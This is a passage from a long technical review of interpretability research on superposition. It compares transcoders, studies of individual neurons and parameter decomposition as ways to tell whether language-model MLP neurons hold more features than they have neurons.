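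Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of one MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B and its transcoder, and found a similarity of only about 0.3, where 1 means the two differ at most in size. Nearly all of that similarity came from latents that closely match single neurons. The remaining latents alone reached only about 0.05. Even a good transcoder should fall short of 1, though, because it should leave out the small, accidental terms that Olah expects superposition to add to the model's own Jacobian. Nobody knows how much of the gap these terms explain.

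A transcoder for a single layer can diverge from the original only within that layer, while a CLT can also skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small network whose first layer checks whether a and b differ and whether c and d differ, and whose second layer checks whether both answers are yes. The CLT reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly but never activated a latent in the second layer. It replaced the two-step computation with a sum of one-step circuits, using a first-layer latent for each of the four input combinations where the final answer is yes, like a lookup table.

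The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut because an active latent can write to another layer while adding little to the penalty. Concatenating two output vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length only √2, and the tanh in the penalty levels off, so the increase can be close to zero. Activating a new latent in the second layer adds much more. However, the example has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table is unusually easy to build. Language models have far too many possible inputs to list, but a CLT might still learn shortcuts for common phrases.

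### Connections that are only interference

Even if every latent were correct, some connections between latents would not belong to the larger network. Suppose the larger network only copies each of the three features in a plane to its next layer. The diagonal entries of WᵀW, which are all 1, are then real connections, and the −½ entries exist only because the directions overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses the term "interference weights" for connections that arise from such overlap.

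One suggested definition of interference is the difference between the observed weights and those of an ideal network without superposition. Another is the weights that could be removed without increasing the loss. These definitions don't always agree, since the ideal network might also contain useful connections that the observed model never learned.

Training a second model from a different random start can help separate real weights from interference weights. In a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the real weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Ignoring small weights is not enough, because in a toy network with more complicated connections, many real weights were as small as the interference weights. Measuring how the loss changes when each weight is removed works better but is far too slow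 for the trillions of connections in a large cross-layer transcoder.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applied this idea to a trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The researchers rewrote the model as about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, transcoder latents and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only worsen the model's predictions, although other connections usually outweigh it.

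Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output increased the loss by only about 0.01, but left about 99 million connections, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers cut the connections to roughly the original number of parameters, the pruned model was much worse.

They suspect that a different set of units would make the network sparser, and a counting argument supports this. Specifying an arbitrary 30% of 331 million connections takes about 290 million bits. The model's 2.9 million parameters hold only about 46 million bits at 16 bits each, and the transcoder's roughly 2.1 million weights hold fewer. The remaining connections must therefore follow some simpler pattern.

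Removing interference gives a wider network that no longer exactly matches the observed model. The hypothesis allows for this, since under it, the observed model is a noisy simulation of the larger network. But this also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because any mismatch between the two networks could be explained away as interference. Checking the loss limits how far this explanation can be used, because removing real connections should usually make the predictions worse.

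The interference is still part of what the observed model does. It may help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, so a network without the interference might not fail on them. Olah and his co-authors think safety research can probably ignore interference weights for many purposes, but they are not fully convinced.

### Checking a circuit that was already known

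Goodfire used its CLT to study a task for which researchers had already found much of the mechanism. GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a two-digit number, which should be greater than 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

The CLT also had latents related to larger numbers, and finding them didn't require the specialised experiments of the earlier study, but they only partly matched that study's findings. One of the most influential latents promoted large numbers mostly regardless of the starting year, so it supported 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another had an effect only when the starting year was 11, more like an entry in a lookup table than a general comparison. Others promoted even numbers or multiples of five and had no clear counterpart in the earlier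 study. Goodfire selected the latents using a single prompt, so combining several prompts might give a cleaner result.

### What the constructions establish

Replacement models are wide, sparse networks that can reproduce part of what a language model's MLP layers do, and their latents often predict nearby effects in the original. These results and the successful swap of "Texas" for "California" are good evidence for the modest reading of the hypothesis, in which the larger network is an approximation. They are much weaker evidence for the literal reading, because replacement models give different outputs on half of the difficult tokens, their predictions about interventions fail over many layers, and their training objective can reward a mechanism that the original model doesn't use.

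All of this concerns the MLP layers, and freezing the attention patterns can hide the most important step. For example, Haiku correctly answers "(B)" when asked to choose the year World War II ended, but the graph does not show how it recognised 1945 as the right answer, because that step determines the attention pattern, which is frozen. Ameisen and colleagues also froze the attention patterns in their intervention tests, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the replacement model computes attention patterns as the original does.

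In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that a transcoder replaces an MLP layer with a different kind of function, so its latents are hard to relate to the weights and neurons that do the original computation. This makes it difficult to predict how the model will behave on unfamiliar text or how editing its weights will affect it. They propose decomposing the model's own weights instead.

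## Studies that read the model's own neurons

The simplest alternative to a replacement model is to study an MLP layer's own neurons, since they already do the layer's computation. Most researchers gave up on this after 2023, when the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in a blind test by Bricken and colleagues. Four studies from 2026 report that neurons in current models are much easier to interpret. If they are right, understanding what an MLP layer does doesn't require a wider network, though understanding other parts of the model may.

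### A second look at InceptionV1

Cammarata published his essay in October 2026 as a working hypothesis. He describes two principles of learning. The first is that a network normally groups related things. The second is superposition, in which a network that has run out of neurons puts unrelated things on the same neuron only because they don't interfere with each other. Many other groupings would have worked almost as well, so knowing what shares a neuron tells you very little, and you have to unfold the network before you can study it. Cammarata argues that real networks mostly follow the first principle.

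Much of his evidence comes from InceptionV1, whose last layer had seemed to consist almost entirely of arbitrary mixtures. He attributes this to the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and to the weak tools researchers had for examining them. He then retrained the network with newer architectural features that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

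He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is a better test, because a smaller network has less room and should mix more unrelated things if superposition is the cause. Instead, the neurons in small networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

The result shows only that a shortage of neurons does not always produce superposition. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues also dropped features, or stored only the sum of two features, when sharing a dimension would have caused too much interference. InceptionV1 has only 1,000 categories to tell apart, while a language model can benefit slightly from learning each of a vast number of rare names and facts.

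### The car circuit

In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found the circuit that led to the term "superposition". They assumed that InceptionV1 was storing its car signal in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

To recover the car feature, a later neuron has to combine the activations of all the dog neurons that store it. Suppose a car activates four dog neurons at 1 each, while a dog of any one breed activates only one of them, also at 1. A neuron that adds up the four activations, subtracts 3 and applies a ReLU is then active for cars and inactive for dogs. If no neuron does anything like this, the network isn't using the dog neurons to store cars, and the connections must have another purpose.

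Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses the combination. He attributes the connections to ordinary generalization and composition. The 2020 article showed no other circuit of this kind, and he knows of none published since.

He has also changed his mind about the neuron for cats and cars. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks it responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. He and his co-authors rejected explanations of this sort in 2020, and a V shape doesn't obviously explain why the neuron responded to cat legs.

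If Cammarata is right, the example that first suggested the hypothesis no longer supports it. Superposition certainly occurs in the toy networks either way, but the argument that they reproduce something researchers had already seen in a real network would be weaker.

### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron begins responding to things related to what it already detects, and can then extend to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and tracked the neurons he found hardest to interpret, they too were extending to related subjects.

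Under superposition, the features that share a neuron should be ones that rarely occur together, whatever they mean. Recursive generalization predicts instead that each of a neuron's meanings is a short step from another. But almost any two subjects can be linked after the fact by a long enough chain of short steps, so convincing evidence requires a record of the neuron acquiring its meanings in the order of the chain during training.

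Even when a neuron's meanings are related, later layers may need to tell them apart. If the model treats "iy" and "do it yourself" differently, it has to use other neurons to distinguish them, so the full meaning depends on a combination of neurons.

### One job per pole

In many newer language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, because it is a gate value multiplied by a weighted sum that can have either sign. With a gate value of 3, for example, sums of 2 and −2 give activations of 6 and −6. Cammarata therefore treats each neuron as having two "poles" and counts each pole's jobs separately.

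From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. The other 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines of the period, which people could count as one job with offshoots or as three jobs. Automated tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. One tool listed unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron because it examined only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

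Counting poles also allows for some superposition. If a neuron's two poles have unrelated jobs, it stores two features at opposite ends of one axis, as the smallest toy network does with W = (1, −1). A layer in which every pole had exactly one job could therefore represent twice as many features as it has neurons. Researchers guided by the hypothesis have looked for far more features than that, using dictionaries tens or hundreds of times as wide as the layer.

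Other researchers were less impressed by the essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who finds it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, since a correct label for every neuron would still not explain how the neurons work together.

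### Circuits made of neurons

The number of units needed to reproduce a behaviour is a more objective measure, because nobody has to judge what the units mean. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* to compare neurons with SAE latents. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". The score was how much more strongly the model predicted the correct form of the verb than the incorrect one.

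For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the units with the most influence on the score. The sentences in a pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. The most influential units formed the circuit, which the researchers tested on 40 other pairs. They first set everything outside the circuit to its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (score with circuit intact − baseline) / (normal score − baseline),

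where the baseline is the score with every unit set to its average. They then did the reverse, setting the circuit's units to their averages and leaving everything else intact. The same fraction is then called completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so it is enough for the task and nothing outside it can do the task instead.

Earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the MLP layer's output, which is already in the coordinates of the residual stream. A single active neuron adds a vector that generally affects all 4,096 coordinates, so it can appear as thousands of active units. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. They think this is because the neurons form a privileged basis, unlike the output coordinates.

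Neurons still did slightly worse than latents until Arora and colleagues changed how they ranked units. The standard method moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other, and averages the effect on the score. This is slow and can be noisy in deep models. The researchers instead froze the model's nonlinear parts at their current values, much as Ameisen and colleagues do in a local replacement model, so a single calculation was enough. They used the frozen model only to choose the neurons and ran the final tests on the original model.

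With the new ranking, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the neuron circuits were about as sparse as those made of SAE latents. The model has about 459,000 neurons, and in the figure of 200, a neuron used at several tokens is counted once for each. Ranking neurons without matched pairs gave similar results.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on the instruction-tuned version of Llama. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the model's answer. Lindsey and colleagues had used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents for their version of the experiment. Because neurons are already part of the model, using them requires no extra training and introduces no error nodes.

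This is strong evidence that finding small circuits in MLP layers doesn't require a wide dictionary, but weaker evidence that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron that helps with verbs in these sentences could do something unrelated in a recipe, and testing one task at a time would not reveal that.

### Switching off the weaker neurons

Tigges and colleagues tested sparsity on general text in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, whose blocks of neurons are called experts. On every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

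A 2.9% rise in loss is small but not negligible. It would raise the loss of 2.00 in the earlier example to about 2.06, which a model could reach with about a third of the compute.

The share of neurons removed also depends on which neurons one counts. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that Tigges and colleagues removed no neurons from the model's "shared expert", which runs on every token. When those neurons are included, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together achieves the same loss with 12%.

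The same post gives results for 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each one, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons the model needed on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the four families of ordinary, dense models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
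| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Larger models may do more computation on each token, so the rising number doesn't show that their neurons are less readable. But it does mean that a complete account of what the model does on one token is longer.

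These numbers are also far from the sparsity of the idealized larger network. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active latents per token, about a thousandth of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs. This comparison overstates the difference, because replacement models have much larger errors and one cross-layer latent can do the work of neurons in several layers. Even so, with 286,000 neurons active, a much sparser description is possible. Small circuits for single tasks are consistent with these high counts, since each task may need only a small fraction of the active neurons.

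In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert's neurons process only the tokens that the router sends them, so they can look selective because the router has already sorted the text. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has reported this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

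### Testing descriptions of neurons

Tigges and colleagues study a neuron mainly by what it does in the network, and only secondarily by the texts that activate it. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then group similar cases into "modes". Most neurons have a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. For example, one neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

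*Feature Visualization* found in 2017 that random directions often look meaningful, so Tigges and colleagues include a set of random directions as a baseline for this analysis. If random directions had as few modes as neurons, the small number would come from the grouping method rather than from the neurons.

They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. A second model, given only the description, could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because even a vague description such as "American geography" would rule out most random text.

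Predicting the neuron's activation token by token is harder. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and substituted its predicted activations, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired this way. The figure covers only the neuron's strong activations. In the third test, new text written from the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that a description identifies something that makes the neuron fire, but the test would also succeed if the description left out a second meaning.

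A neuron's second meaning is most likely to go unnoticed among its weaker activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with one concept consistently respond to others, and that different concepts tend to occupy separate ranges of activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is usually around 8 for one concept and around 3 for another. Anyone who looks only at activations above 5 will find only the first concept. Many neurons in Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value network would also have seemed to have a single meaning if examined this way.

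The small rise in loss partly answers this objection, because it shows that the weaker activations matter little on average. They could still matter in rare cases, though, and those may be the cases that are important for safety. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes a related point about the prompts on which researchers study neurons. One original aim of interpretability was to anticipate problems in untested situations, and a description that works on ordinary text may not cover those situations.

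### What neurons add to the stream

A neuron always adds multiples of the same vector to the residual stream, so Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. They translated the vectors into words with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which averages Jacobians over many positions in text to estimate which concepts a vector in the middle of the model stands for. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026 warns that some of these positions contribute very noisy values, which can distort the average.

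One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both of these seemingly unrelated cases, it promotes "John" in the model's output. An earlier automated description, based on what activates the neuron, doesn't mention the name.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could contribute one concept through its positive pole and an unrelated one through its negative pole without contributing both at once. The result also depends on the J-lens, which can only find concepts that show up as words.

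Shone and Dunlap tested two other common objections to reading neurons. The first is that neurons in different layers can't be compared because each layer represents things in its own way. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second is that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts. A fact spread over several readable neurons is quite different from one stored in a combination of unrelated neurons, which is how Cammarata and his co-authors once thought InceptionV1 represented cars.

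Neurons have also been useful in practice. In a companion post, Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors to the stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. But a direction can be useful without being a true feature, as the results for SAEs with partly random directions showed.

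### Clean neurons and a crowded stream

Readable neurons don't rule out superposition in the residual stream. Three features can share two dimensions of the stream while three neurons each respond to exactly one of them. Each neuron measures the stream along one feature's direction, and its ReLU removes the interference from the other features as long as only one feature is active.

If nearly every neuron had its own meaning, features in the residual stream would almost have to overlap. One MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, and each adds its vector to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of those vectors can be at right angles to each other, so if the neurons represent more independent features than that, some must overlap. All 32 layers together have 112 neurons for every dimension. But many neurons may represent the same concept, as the results on facts suggest, so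 there could be far fewer distinct features than neurons.

The evidence therefore bears on one part of the hypothesis, the claim that MLP neurons are themselves in superposition. If h in h = Wx is the list of a layer's neuron activations and every neuron represents one feature, W can have a single nonzero entry in each column, and the larger network is no wider than the observed one at that layer. If h is the residual stream, W can still have far more columns than rows. None of the four studies shows that the stream's coordinates are readable or explains how attention layers select what to copy.

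Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need different tools for different parts of a model. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLP layers as already fairly sparse and tractable. He expects the residual stream to require a learned decomposition whose features can have several dimensions, and attention to require a decomposition of the weights.

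Even within MLP layers, how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question, as Cammarata says. Shafran, Geiger and Geva, in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, build features from groups of neurons instead of single ones. Finding some meaningful groups would not be enough to revive the claim about neurons, since two neurons can share two features without the layer holding more features than neurons. Researchers would need to find more independent features than the layer has neurons, along with later weights that use them. Cammarata could not find this in the car circuit.

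## Counting mechanisms in the weights

If a layer computes more features than it has neurons, its weights must contain more separate mechanisms than there are neurons. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to count these mechanisms by splitting the weights into parts that each do a small piece of the computation. SAEs and transcoders describe a model's activations instead.

### Splitting a matrix into parts

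The simplest part of a weight matrix has one input direction, V, and one output direction, U. It measures the incoming activation vector along V, multiplies U by the result and adds this to the output. Written as a matrix, the part is UVᵀ, which has "rank one". Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of such parts, which they call subcomponents:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Training keeps the remainder Δ small. Any matrix can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways, so the sum alone doesn't identify any mechanisms.

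Suppose three neurons each measure the stream along one of the three arrows in a plane. The standard method, singular value decomposition, splits their weights into only two parts, because the stream has two dimensions. In one such split, the first part measures the stream along the first arrow, and the second measures it at right angles to that arrow. When only the second feature is active, the model needs both parts. Removing the first part, for example, lowers the second neuron's input from 1 to 0.75.

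A split into three parts, one per neuron, works better. When only the first feature is active, the neurons' inputs are 1, −½ and −½, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Shrinking or removing the second and third parts then doesn't change any neuron's activation. Each feature on its own therefore requires only one part. To find such splits, Bushnaq and colleagues allow more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.

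### Learning which parts an input needs

For each token, a second network estimates how much the model needs each subcomponent, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each subcomponent by some number between its g and 1, then runs the model with the altered weights. A subcomponent with g = 1 is unchanged, while one with g = 0 may be kept, shrunk or removed. The model's predictions should hardly change, whichever number is used. A penalty on g keeps it low for subcomponents the model doesn't need.

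Without this penalty, the method could mark every subcomponent as necessary on every input, which would reproduce the model perfectly without explaining how it works. Another penalty discourages subcomponents that are needed very often, because these may combine several mechanisms.

The unneeded subcomponents must be removable in any combination, not just all at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as needed. The rule also excludes a lookup table with a separate subcomponent for every training text. Such a table would work if only the right entry were switched on, but any other entries left in would spoil the output.

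### From toy networks to a language model

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output, then trained the few largest contributors to reproduce that output by themselves. It recovered features that a toy network had stored in superposition, and it separated the 100 functions that the compressed-computation network computed with 50 neurons.

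Each component in that version was as large as the whole model, so 10,000 components for a model with 28 million weights would take 280 billion numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used rank-one subcomponents instead, and tested which ones were necessary by removing a random amount of each. In toy networks with two or three MLP layers, each subcomponent of the input matrices mattered for a single input feature.

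Random removal rarely finds the most damaging combination, so Goodfire's 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the permitted removals that most change the model's predictions and trains against them. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. That count includes the tables that convert tokens to and from vectors, which they did not decompose.

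The adversarial search can reveal that a small set of subcomponents doesn't fully explain a prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six subcomponents raises this to 0.895, but it falls below 0.0005 when an adversary chooses how much of the others to put back. Pruning with the adversary kept 150 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits have the same weakness, because few researchers test them this way.

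VPD also separates functions that several attention heads share. One pair of subcomponents makes most of the heads in a layer attend to recent tokens, and removing their contribution removes that attention in all of those heads. At a given sparsity, VPD raised the model's loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when both methods had matching training objectives.

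### Fewer subcomponents than neurons

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with 38,912 subcomponents, and about a quarter stayed live, meaning their average g was above one millionth.

| Layer | Live subcomponents (attention and MLP) | Needed per token | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 3,072 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 3,072 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 3,072 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 3,072 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 | 12,288 |

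The total is lower than the number of neurons, even though it includes subcomponents in attention. If every neuron had a single function, with one subcomponent leading into it and one leading out, the MLP layers alone would have 24,576 subcomponents. In layer 1, the attention matrices have 386 live subcomponents. If this count and the layer's total use the same definition of "live", the two MLP matrices have only 462 between them.

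The count doesn't seem to depend on how many subcomponents the researchers provide. They repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many, and the number in use stayed about the same. The transcoders they trained for comparison used more latents with larger dictionaries. A VPD count is therefore better evidence about the model than the number of latents in a dictionary.

Suppose a layer with 3,072 neurons had 10,000 mechanisms, each computing something different that later layers use. There wouldn't be enough neurons for each mechanism to have its own, so mechanisms would have to share neurons, which is computation in superposition. If there were fewer mechanisms than neurons, they might still share neurons, but they wouldn't have to.

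A count above the number of neurons would not be conclusive either. The neuron that promotes "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel could need two input subcomponents, one for each subject, even though it always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. The compressed-computation network is another reason for caution, because its apparent advantage probably didn't come from superposition.

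### The case against superposition in neurons

Linda Linsefors, a co-author of the VPD paper, goes further than the paper. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (27 November 2026), she argues that a typical transformer compresses features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. Her claim is about well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity has no need for superposition anywhere.

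She thinks superposition everywhere would create too much noise. In the earlier example with a million features in 1,000 dimensions, interference had a standard deviation of 0.1 and caused about 0.3 false readings per input. If overlapping neurons added an equal amount of independent noise, the standard deviation would rise to 0.14 and false readings to about 200 per input.

However, the problem is less severe in wider layers. In the hand-built rotation networks, sharing neurons allowed a layer to hold more circuits once it was more than about 250 times as wide as a single circuit. By that rule, a layer of 3,072 neurons could hold about 2,400 four-neuron circuits, compared with 768 without sharing. The rule comes from one kind of circuit and may not apply to a trained model, but it suggests that noise limits superposition in neurons without ruling it out.

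Linsefors also argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. The model that VPD decomposed has 16 neurons for every dimension of its stream. Whatever early layers compute for later ones has to share those dimensions, whereas each MLP layer has its own neurons.

A model could use some of its neurons to correct errors, but Linsefors doubts that this would be worth the neurons it takes. In the rotation networks, the on/off signal doubled the number of neurons per circuit, so sharing neurons had to double the number of circuits just to make up for it.

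Her remaining argument, the VPD count, is the only one of the four based on a decomposition of a trained language model, so her case depends heavily on whether the count is right.

### More facts than neurons

Language models know more facts than they have neurons, but Linsefors disputes that this requires superposition. A model could store many facts without superposition by building them from shared parts. Twenty neurons that are each on or off have about a million combinations, so a model could distinguish a million subjects using neurons with broad meanings, such as "German" or "physicist". Shone and Dunlap found that facts depend on many neurons for related concepts, which is consistent with this kind of storage.

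Shared parts work best for facts that follow a pattern. Knowing that someone was a German physicist makes some birthplaces more likely, but it doesn't identify Ulm as Einstein's. A model needs some way to store each arbitrary association like this one.

*MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an MLP layer can do this without a neuron for each fact. A Hebbian memory stores an association by adding the product of two patterns, one for the question and one for the answer, to weights that all the associations share. The paper gives a formula that sets these weights without training, and the resulting layer can recall facts inside a transformer. The layer needs roughly F log F parameters to store F facts, which is the best possible rate of growth.

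An MLP layer can store many more facts than it has neurons because the facts are stored in its weights. A layer with 3,072 neurons and a 768-dimensional residual stream has about 4.7 million weights. If each weight stored 2 bits, and each fact took 10 bits to pick one of about a thousand answers, the layer could hold over 900,000 facts, or about 300 per neuron.

But this construction only partly supports Linsefors. Each fact has its own pattern of neuron activations, and there are more patterns than neurons, so the patterns must overlap. This is superposition in the neurons if each fact counts as a feature, but if only the subjects and answers count, the layer could be described as a lookup operation with no extra features. Garcia and colleagues cite evidence that trained language models store facts at close to the optimal rate, but models could reach that rate with a different arrangement.

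### What the count could miss

The definition of "live" excludes very rare mechanisms. A subcomponent that is essential for one token in two million and unneeded for the rest has an average g of 0.0000005 and counts as dead. Elhage and colleagues expected language models to have features this rare. A model with 67 million parameters may have learned few of them, but a large model could have a great many.

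VPD can also combine mechanisms that it should separate, which lowers the count. One subcomponent in the "princess" circuit responds to women's names and words about women, but also to other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones. In a discussion of the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues expect difficulty when many circuits in a layer are active on every token, or when circuits are always active together.

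The subcomponents that VPD marks as needed also leave out some of what the model has learned. Keeping only those with g above 0.1 raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.95, a level the original model reached after about 11% of its training. With all subcomponents switched on, the loss is 2.72. Many small contributions therefore come from subcomponents that VPD marks as unneeded on a given token. Some of these subcomponents may already be counted as live, because a live subcomponent can help a little on tokens where it isn't marked as needed.

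The adversarial test may be biased against superposition. Suppose that 10,000 unneeded subcomponents each add an error of 0.001 to some output, with a random sign. The errors mostly cancel when all the subcomponents are kept, but an adversary that removes those with negative errors leaves a total error of about 5. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary can exploit such interference, and that demanding complete robustness could rule out valid decompositions. A model with a lot of superposition would be especially vulnerable, so training could favour a decomposition with fewer parts. The toy results show that parameter decomposition can recover features from superposition at a small scale, but not that it can do so with thousands of circuits.

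In practice the decomposition is far from completely robust. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the model's predictions differ from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83, and after 320 steps by 40.2.

The low count in layer 1 is also hard to reconcile with a model at full capacity. The layer's two MLP matrices would normally need 768 rank-one parts each, but they seem to have only 462 live ones in total. The layer might have much unused capacity, which would make it a poor test of Linsefors's claim. Other possible explanations are that each mechanism uses many neurons, or that VPD missed or merged some mechanisms.

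So small a model may also not be typical. inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons per token, but this doesn't show whether their mechanisms outnumber their neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to apply VPD to larger models. Counting the mechanisms in a model with much wider layers would be a stronger test, since noise is less of an obstacle to sharing neurons in wider layers.
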